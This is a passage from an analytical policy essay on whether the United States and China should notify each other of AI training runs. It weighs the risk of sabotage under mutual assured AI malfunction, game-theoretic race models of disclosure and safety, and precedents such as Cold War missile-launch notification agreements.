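A notice can invite theft and imitation, which shrink the sender's lead. It can also invite preventive action, in which the rival attacks to stop the lead from growing, as in Fearon's commitment problem. A rival that has already stolen the model has less reason to attack, so the better a government protects its weights, the more it has to worry that a rival will choose sabotage instead.

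### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, claim that states would sabotage a rival that came close to dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone had such AI might develop weapons faster than its rivals could counter them and perhaps disable their nuclear forces. Rivals would not trust its promises to refrain. They would therefore act first, moving from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to gain such dominance. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

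If they are right, announcing a timetable is dangerous. The invented notice for Laboratory A gave an address and an end date of 30 May, so rivals would know how long they had to interrupt the training. After that date, a saboteur would have to find every copy of the finished weights. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that an openly announced project to build superintelligence would provoke this kind of response. They still want states to accept inspections that protect confidential information, so that rivals can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary work. By their reasoning, a state would be safer announcing an ordinary run than hiding it.

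Critics doubt that the threat would work, and some doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive at all. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal American models. A comment on their essay argued that a few months could still matter a great deal once AI systems did the research themselves and progress sped up. In the RAND volume, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, keep its systems off networks and vary its means of delivery. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a rival may attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never going to happen.

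In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that chips and data centres are poor guides to AI progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much. China might needlessly alarm Washington by stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, or make a breakthrough that American spies miss. Spying on a laboratory to measure its progress is also hard to distinguish from spying to copy its work. A state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to understate its progress, and therefore to notify rivals of less than it is doing.

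Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states can watch for one activity, a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human help. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They say the line needn't be exact, since no state has brought down the American power grid even though nobody knows precisely what the response would be. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, while outsiders might not notice a laboratory gradually handing its research over to AI.

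Sabotage also might not stop a project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis expects it mostly to cause delays. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version, and the Stuxnet worm probably reached only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Stuxnet as a precedent, along with Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. None of those targets could have answered with a large nuclear strike on the attacker's homeland. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might well decide not to try one.

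Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful if it made the state spend money on defences or choose less alarming methods. They also say that most of the dangers their critics describe come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is fair, but it doesn't show that open threats would reduce those dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if laboratories become very hard to sabotage by stealth, only the threat of missiles will remain.

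Abecassis raises the most awkward problem for notification. Supporters of MAIM say the threat of sabotage would persuade a rival to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections, or something like them, to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and add formal checks later, which works only if the espionage is good enough at the start. Wildeford and Delaney mention an opposite policy, which they consider risky, in which the United States would protect its laboratories, promise massive retaliation and deliberately make the laboratories' progress hard to judge. A government that chose this policy would send no informative notices.

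Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making a country's AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In the worked example, a more resilient country would have a security cost below 12t, so it could disclose more.

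Nobody has tested whether one nuclear power would sabotage another's AI work. But even a small risk of attack may outweigh what a government expects to gain from telling a rival where and when its work will take place.

### What silence costs

The main argument for transparency is Sheehan's warning that leaders who know nothing of a rival's safety measures will assume it has none. In the RAND volume, Kreps extends the argument from safety to capability. Rivals cannot count AI systems as they can count missiles, so each prepares for the worst and alarms the other. Kreps compares this with 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises. Kreps proposes a moderate remedy in which both sides publish test results and signs of how much computing they use but keep their designs private. Kreps admits that a state that does this alone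 may put itself at a disadvantage.

Iraq is the best evidence for the worst-case argument. Before the war, American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of active weapons programmes and inferred them largely from Iraq's past skill at concealment. Saddam remained secretive and was overthrown, although openness might have brought him down sooner.

*AI Dialogue with China*, a May 2026 commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, gives the contrary case. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, which the other parties underestimated. The institute favours talks with China but not binding limits, because an AI programme that keeps such an agreement looks the same as one that breaks it. It also cites Japan's withdrawal from the interwar naval treaties in 1934,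 which left the other navies with years of plans made under the treaties' limits. That example is less relevant to notification, since a state that only reports its training runs can still make them as large as it likes.

How dangerous silence is depends on what the rival already suspects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 100 if another state came to dominate it, that an attack would cost the rival 20, and that half of such attacks succeed. If the rival puts the probability of a bid for dominance at q, attacking pays when

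q × 0.5 × 100 > 20, or q > 40%.

If the rival puts the probability of a bid for dominance, q, at 50% and the run is in fact ordinary, a notice it can check might lower q to 10% and prevent an attack. If q is already 10%, silence is safe, and notice of a real bid could raise q above 40% and provoke an attack. Openness therefore helps most when the truth is less alarming than the rival's guess. A notice the rival can't check will do little in either case, because a state making a bid for dominance would also call its run ordinary.

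The rival will also draw conclusions from silence. Suppose that 20 of 100 training projects are bids for dominance that no government would announce. If governments announce 90% of the other 80, only eight ordinary projects stay secret, and an unannounced project has a 20 in 28 chance, or 71%, of being a bid. If they announce only 10%, 72 ordinary projects stay secret and the chance is 22%. Washington and Beijing are much closer to the second case because neither normally announces training runs, so keeping quiet arouses little extra suspicion. Silence would become much more suspicious only after both had made a habit of giving notice, which makes it hard for either to begin.

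The balance of benefit and risk is better for sharing information about safety. Sheehan calls for an exchange about tests and guardrails, which need not include the date of the next training run or the number of chips. Sheehan thinks a technique that made a rival's model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. Tests for dangerous abilities need more care, because working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it.

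## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

A notice can calm a rival that fears the worst, but it also reveals how the race stands. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a mathematical model of a race to develop AI in which teams that know more about each other's abilities often cut more corners on safety. One might expect the opposite, since a government that overestimates its competitor will hurry for no good reason.

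### A race in which the best score wins

In the model, n teams compete to build an AI first. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. That team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

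A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds exactly one point to a team's score, so when µ is large, skill matters more than recklessness.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se × ε/µ. It also takes an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en).

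If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more precautions because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take fewer to improve their chances. In the model's equilibrium, a team's level of safety is s = x/(en − e + 1), where x is its capability, n is the number of teams, and e is the enmity between them, which runs from 0 (a rival's safe win is as good as the team's own) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster).

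If everyone knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The leader can raise its safety until these values are equal, at s = Δ/e, without tempting the second team to overtake.

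Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster. In every case, s cannot exceed 1.

| What the teams know | Safety level with n teams | Risk of disaster with two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(2e) if µ < 2e, otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ < 1 + e, otherwise (1 + e)²/(3µ²) |
| All capabilities | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/(3e) if µ < e, otherwise e/µ − e²/(3µ²) |

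Disclosing capabilities makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. For example, if two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 2 and capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0 know neither capability, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.7 and 0.5, the stronger team wins by 0.7 to 0.5, and the risk is 30%. If they know both capabilities, the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.4, the size of its lead, without falling behind, so the risk is 60%. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, the risk would instead fall from 10% to zero once both teams knew them, because the weaker team would see that it could not win.

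Over all possible pairs, the balance depends on enmity and on how much skill matters:

| Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

The risk is lowest throughout when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but Washington and Beijing can't return to that state. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A laboratory today can test its own models. Notification would therefore move the two countries from knowing only their own capability (the fourth column) to knowing each other's as well (the fifth), which raises the risk in the first and third rows and lowers it in the second. At an enmity of 0.5, disclosure lowers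 the risk if µ is below about 1.7 and raises it above that. This is because, when each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µ². Once they know each other's capability, the winner is dangerous whenever the two are close, and the chance of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ.

The model's percentages are not forecasts. It makes the extreme assumption that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and it assumes that the loser's AI never harms anyone. It also assumes that teams choose only once, with no chance to bargain or react, and that the better score always wins. Still, the model gives a rough idea of how small a lead is too small to be safe. One point of capability equals the time that full precautions would take. If that were six months, a leader three months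 ahead would have Δ = 0.5. It could take full precautions against a rival with an enmity of 0.5, but only half of them against one with an enmity of 1. Three months is roughly the public gap between the best American models and the best Chinese open-weight model.

### Adding luck

Real research depends partly on luck, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but let the lower score win some of the time. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

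1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how reliably a better score wins. A state that leads by 0.2 points wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 73% if m = 5 and 98% if m = 20.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness (m), because cutting corners is only worthwhile if the extra points are likely to decide the race. For an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosing capabilities makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. At m = 6, a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. In a less decisive race, even close rivals gain little from recklessness, so they have less reason to panic when they learn how close they are. The main danger is then that a weak state gambles because it doesn't know how far behind it is, which disclosure can prevent.

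Even in a decisive race, disclosure does not always do much harm. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of 49.5% with or without disclosure for these same values of enmity and µ.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own precautions, so both take fewer and the risk rises, whatever they know about each other's progress. This version is closer to AI, because a laboratory in second place also trains and runs powerful models.

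They illustrate their results with four historical cases:

- **Missiles.** In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-produced intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.
- **Satellites.** The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Washington that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead. The United States sped up a programme that had suffered repeated delays and launched its first satellite four months later.
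- **South Africa's bomb.** South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not start programmes in response.
- **The Non-Proliferation Treaty.** Most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and don't try to catch up.

The missile and satellite cases fit the model best, but they were chosen to illustrate the argument, and historians could explain each in other ways. The missile case also shows that false notices can backfire. The Soviet Union hoped that exaggerating its lead would discourage the Americans, but the claim provoked a build-up that left the Soviet Union far behind.

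It is hard to judge whether AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as progress becomes more predictable. In 1939 and 1940, when physicists were still publishing important results, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending and secrecy grew. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023, when they still thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress has since been fast and fairly steady, which by their reasoning makes the race more decisive and weakens the case for disclosing capabilities.

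### When rivals can react to each other

In a race that lasts years, each side has time to watch the other and hold back when the other does. Several models from 2026 cover such races, and most of their results are more favorable to transparency.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms developing a dangerous technology, and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. But each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. During that delay, the firm that stopped first falls behind, and the danger continues because the other is still working. If the average delay is too long, neither firm has a reason to stop first, and both may race until a disaster happens. In a numerical example, this can happen once the average delay exceeds 15 periods.

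Faster news doesn't always help if the firms distrust each other and each thinks the other may never be willing to stop. If news is slow, they can still agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for proof that the other has complied would be too dangerous. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each waits for the other and neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first, trusting that a willing rival will follow, only when news is faster still. In an example where each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, stopping is possible if the average delay is longer than 2.3 periods, impossible between 2.3 and about 0.6, and possible again below that. A verification system that works moderately well could therefore be worse than a poor one. This depends on a rather narrow range of trust, but distrust between Washington and Beijing makes the possibility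 worth taking seriously.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can slow down instead of stopping for good. Full speed is 1, and the firms can hold themselves to a slower speed g that safety research can match. Each firm sees only the models its rival releases. A firm that secretly works at full speed for a time L before its rival notices gains a lead of L × (1 − g). If g is one half and the secret lasts six months, the cheater gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. When the danger is moderate, the firms can keep to the slower speed only if L is short enough. When the danger is low, they race however quickly they would detect cheating, and when it is high enough, they can hold back even if detection takes a long time. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress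 before release, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the laboratory. The same would apply to governments that hold back finished models.

The amount of warning a state needs also changes with time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a leader and a follower that both pause. The follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. Because that share shrinks as the gap closes, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a follower that secretly restarted could close the same gap in 5.7 months. The leader would have to detect the restart sooner, which would require better and more expensive monitoring. In Gan's example, both countries are willing to pay for it until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs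 half as much. These numbers come from an invented scenario, but any notification agreement would face the same problem, since a month's delay in a notice matters more as chips accumulate.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about disclosure. In its model, each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states are most tempted to race when they are almost level. A pause is more feasible when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, because racing might not succeed. A notice reporting a breakthrough would reduce that uncertainty and could restart the race.

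The models conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is only slightly behind can cause panic, while learning that it is still keeping to an agreed limit lets the other side keep to it too. A government could in principle show that it is keeping to the limit without revealing its progress, for instance by letting an inspector confirm that no training run exceeded a ceiling. An ordinary notice of a training run, with its chip count and dates, reveals both.

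### Why silence doesn't force everyone to disclose

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how competition can force out private information without any rule. Suppose ten sellers offer goods of quality 1 to 10, and each can prove its quality for free. Buyers pay silent sellers the average quality of those who stay silent:

1. If everyone is silent, the average is 5.5. Sellers 6 to 10 do better by proving their quality.
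2. The silent sellers are now 1 to 5, with an average of 3. Sellers 4 and 5 disclose.
3. The average falls to 2, and seller 3 discloses. It falls to 1.5, and seller 2 discloses.

Once every better seller has disclosed its quality, buyers can infer that the one still silent is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked between states, they would not need a treaty on notification, because rivals would assume the worst of any government that kept quiet about its AI work.

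The argument fails if disclosure is expensive. If proof costs each seller 1, the process stops with sellers 1 to 3 still silent. At a cost of 3, sellers 1 to 7 stay silent, and at a cost of 5 nobody discloses. Similarly, a state that gives notice may lose some or all of its lead to theft, imitation or sabotage. This loss would probably be greatest for the strongest programmes, which would have to disclose first.

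A notice is also hard to check, unlike goods that a buyer can test. If a weak state can send the same notice as a strong one, the notice does little to convince rivals of either state's strength, and neither state loses much by staying silent.

The most important difference is that the sellers all want to look good, whereas a state may gain from hiding either strength or weakness, as Fearon argued. When a state stays silent, its rival can't tell which it is hiding. The rival also doesn't know whether the government has anything to disclose, since a laboratory may not have told its government.

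Unravelling can still happen on narrower questions, where everyone would like to give the same answer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a defender whose AI system knows whether it is strong or weak and can prove it to an attacker. The paper shows that the AI would always reveal strength, since that prevents an attack, so the attacker reads silence as weakness. The defender can be better off if it commits beforehand to reveal nothing in either case. The same reasoning favours a policy of no comment for secret programmes. If a government announced every successful safety test, rivals would read its silence about the next one as a failure, so it has to decide whether to issue notices before it knows what they would contain.

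### What leaders and followers want to hide

The leader has more to lose from imitation than a follower does. If a follower gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries, as in Gan's scenario, slowing the spread of those discoveries protects the lead. A leader that is far ahead may still want to prove it, since a follower that knows it can't win has less reason to gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 served partly to deter rivals. A leader that is only slightly ahead does better if the follower overestimates the gap.

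*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal gives the follower a reason to admit that it is behind, but also a reason to exaggerate how far.

A follower's hostility matters as well as how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable follower refrains from using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. The dangerous follower is hostile and capable enough to risk using the technology first. Such a state has good reason to hide how close it is, because a leader that found out would hurry. A follower that is far behind may also want to look weak, to win help or lighter terms. If both kinds of follower would say they are far behind, the leader learns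 very little from the claim.

American officials already suspect Beijing of saying it is behind in order to win concessions. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a Los Angeles Times report from May 2026, warned that AI talks could repeat this pattern. It cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization and cybersecurity negotiations under President Obama, both of which Washington came to see as bad deals. The report offered no direct evidence that Beijing planned to do this with AI, and there is a good deal of evidence that China really was behind. According to Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, the heads of top Chinese laboratories had complained publicly about their shortage of computing power, and some had said they might never catch up.

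Remler doubted Beijing's claim that it had little interest in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. China describes its strategy as putting AI to use in industry. Sheehan told the newspaper that people in the American AI world find this so hard to believe that they wonder about a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Most insiders took the Chinese strategy at face value. But Beijing can't easily prove that no such programme exists, so Washington struggles to tell whether its statements are honest or tactical.

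Beijing has its own doubts about disclosing first. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, quotes a post that the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published shortly before that September's talks. CCTV asked whether the United States should investigate its own companies, and let third parties audit them, before asking China to disclose risks. Whatever its motive, a follower gains from this order because it learns the leader's position before revealing its own. The think tank also argues that Beijing has reason to want answers, because Chinese leaders probably worry more about an American laboratory rushing out an uncontrollable model than about their own companies, and a rogue AI that caused chaos in China could threaten the party's rule.

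On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he had also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. In these models' terms, Bessent assumes an enmity close to 1 and a rival that races whatever the United States does. If both assumptions are right, racing may well be the best reply, and telling China about American progress would mostly help China.

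The second assumption is the weaker one. Fudenberg and Koh show that at moderate levels of danger, racing and restraint can both be stable. Each side races because it expects the other to, even though both would prefer to slow down together. China's behaviour while the United States is racing is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the United States offered to stop. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would not slow down one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. Neither Bessent nor Graylin can be sure, since nobody has tried such an offer. A short pause would also lose the leader less ground than Bessent implies if Gan is right that a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up.

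Bessent soon became more flexible. Eight days later, the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. In November, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The model by Armstrong and colleagues can be used to estimate how much such an exchange might reduce the risk. If better testing methods halved the time that full precautions take, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. For two bitter rivals, raising µ from 2 to 4 would cut the risk from 33% to 8% if each knew only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% if each also knew the other's.

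## When rivals have notified each other: missiles, accidents and hotlines

Race models give mixed results on how much rivals should tell each other, but there is also evidence from history. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of certain nuclear accidents and missile launches. The United States and Russia still appear to exchange launch notices, even though Russia is at war in Ukraine and no treaty caps either country's long-range nuclear weapons any longer. Such agreements are called confidence-building measures, and they lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. The United States and China have far fewer of them, and their crisis lines have often failed.

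### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by telegram. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his staff could only pray that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office. Ruhl (2024) retells the story in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* to show how badly the two governments needed a faster connection.

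The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a hotline before the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet Union offered it only as part of a much larger disarmament programme, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. In December 1962 the United States suggested a set of smaller measures that the two sides could adopt one at a time, and they signed the hotline agreement the following June. The hotline only carries messages, and neither government has to report anything over it. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* dates its first use to the Six-Day War of 1967. President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn President Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election.

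A duty to notify came with the accidents agreement of 30 September 1971. The text, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, requires each side to warn the other in three situations:

- An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The notice must be immediate.
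- Missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or somebody appears to be interfering with those systems, in a way that could create a risk of nuclear war. This notice must also be immediate.
- One side plans to launch a missile beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. This notice must come in advance.

In other unexplained nuclear incidents, a government "may inform the other Party" but does not have to. It can therefore keep an accident secret, however embarrassing, if there was no prospect of a detonation.

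The American negotiators had wanted roughly these notices from the start. The Soviets had asked for more, including joint action against attacks by third countries and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Hawaii-based research institute Pacific Forum, traces how the two governments settled on the narrower list.

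### Twenty-four hours' notice of a missile launch

The 1971 agreement did not cover most missile tests, because most of the missiles did not fly towards the other side. These tests could still cause alarm. When the Soviet Union tested four submarine-launched missiles in 1980, the American warning system projected that one was heading for the United States, and officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat. Maloney (2024), in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*, cites an estimate that the system would have about two minutes to determine whether an attack was real.

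Ships and aircraft already received some warning of missile tests. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, each navy announces dangerous areas three to five days ahead. But the navies need not say what the danger is, so a warning could be for a missile test or gunnery practice.

In 1982 President Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other of every long-range missile test. The Soviet government refused to discuss such measures apart from a full arms treaty, so the idea became part of the negotiations on START, the treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. In May 1988 the United States suggested making it a separate agreement. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the Soviets agreed on a Sunday and handed over a draft very similar to the American one. The foreign ministers signed the agreement two days later, on 31 May.

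The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* covers intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). A country planning a launch must give notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. The notice is valid for four days. The country doesn't have to send another notice if it postpones the launch within that time or cancels it.

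Much of the required notice can be vague. For a launch from a submarine, the sender need only name a sea or bay, or one quadrant of an ocean. A quarter of the Pacific covers about 40 million square kilometres, roughly four times the area of the United States, so the notice does little to help anyone find the submarine. The sender must give coordinates for the impact area but can make that area as large as it likes. The notice doesn't have to include the missile's design, its accuracy or the purpose of the test.

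A launch notice is also easy to check. Early-warning satellites and radars show whether a missile took off from the stated area and came down where the sender said it would. They also immediately detect a launch made without a notice.

Officials rather than presidents handle the messages, which pass through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The two governments created the centres in 1987 and staffed them with translators and experts. The centres also exchange notices under other arms agreements, so they have regular work even without a crisis.

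### Agreements that asked for more

The START treaty of 1991 added telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight. These include velocity and acceleration and, unlike a launch notice, show how well each stage and the guidance system worked. Each side had to state which radio frequencies it would use and whether it would encrypt the signal, and it normally had to share the data with the other side. The two countries did this as part of a treaty that limited those same missiles, and the provisions lapsed in December 2009.

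A more ambitious plan was never carried out. In 2000 the two governments agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock, exchanging data from their early-warning systems. A companion agreement would have added notices of shorter-range missile launches and space launches, before and after they took place. Talks on implementing the plan stalled in 2001. The Bush administration cared more about missile defence, and the two sides also quarrelled over funding, liability and tax. Russia then refused to carry out the companion agreement while NATO's missile defences in Europe went ahead.

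Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail. The history fits this, although missile defence might also have wrecked a more modest plan.

The 1988 agreement was tested more recently when Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, on 28 February 2023. New START had its own system of notices about the missiles and bombers it limited. Russia's foreign ministry said in October 2023 that it was still sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, and in November 2024 Russia even notified Washington before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. The State Department wrote in April 2025 that the 1988 agreement remained in force "independent of New START". A 1989 agreement, under which each side gives 14 days' notice of one large heavy-bomber exercise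 a year, also remained in force.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The evidence that launch notices have continued since then is weaker, because the governments keep most information about compliance confidential. Neither side has accused the other of stopping, so Alberque and colleagues infer that the exchange continues. Either government would probably complain if the other stopped, which makes the inference reasonable but not conclusive.

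Russia therefore stopped sending one set of notices and kept sending another, to the same rival and during the same war. The notices it kept reveal less. They also rest on a separate agreement with no expiry date, which either side can leave only after 12 months' written notice. It is hard to say whether the limited disclosure or the separate agreement mattered more. If the launch notices had stayed inside the START treaty in 1988, they might have ended with it.

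### China and Russia, India and Pakistan

In 2009 China signed a launch notification agreement with Russia, which Maloney calls China's first bilateral arms control agreement. It covers ballistic missiles with ranges over 2,000 km that fly toward the other country, and in 2020 the two governments extended it for ten years. China and Russia were already on good terms, so the agreement is weak evidence of what Beijing would offer a rival, but it does show that China's objection to an agreement with Washington is not one of principle.

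India and Pakistan are rivals, but since 2005 an agreement has required each to give the other at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day period in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles. Under a 1988 agreement, they have also exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities, with coordinates, every year since 1992, through several crises.

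India and Pakistan's exchange of lists is the closest precedent for a routine declaration of data centres. Saboteurs could misuse either kind of list, but India and Pakistan have promised not to attack the places on theirs. A government worried about the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would probably want a similar promise before giving its rival the addresses of its data centres.

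India and Pakistan have been less open about accidents. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace and crashed. India did not use its hotlines to Pakistan, and acknowledged the accident 48 hours later at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate. Pakistan already knew a missile had come down, so an immediate call would have revealed little except that India had made a serious mistake.

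The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on missiles with about 150 members, shows how much reciprocity matters. Members are supposed to notify each other of launches, but China has never joined. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not sending them. The United States began sending its own in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume.

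### Launch notices between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have no standing agreement to notify each other of missile launches. Alberque and colleagues give several likely reasons for China's reluctance. It may fear that American intelligence services would learn from the notices when and where to watch. It may not want critics to count its tests, since in 2021 it tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined. Its leaders also worry that if crises became safer, the United States would take more risks in East Asia. A launch agreement would also solve a fairly small problem, because China does not normally test missiles eastward and American tests over the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory.

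The worry that advance notice helps rivals gather intelligence on a missile test is plausible but easy to overstate. With 24 hours' warning, a ship at 20 knots could cover about 890 km, and an aircraft could get much further. But China already announces danger areas to ships and aircraft before many of its missile tests, and intelligence services can read those announcements too.

On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 km into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. It gave 24 hours' notice to the United States and several other countries, including Australia and New Zealand. A Pentagon spokesperson called the notification a "step in the right direction". That November the United States notified China before testing a Minuteman missile.

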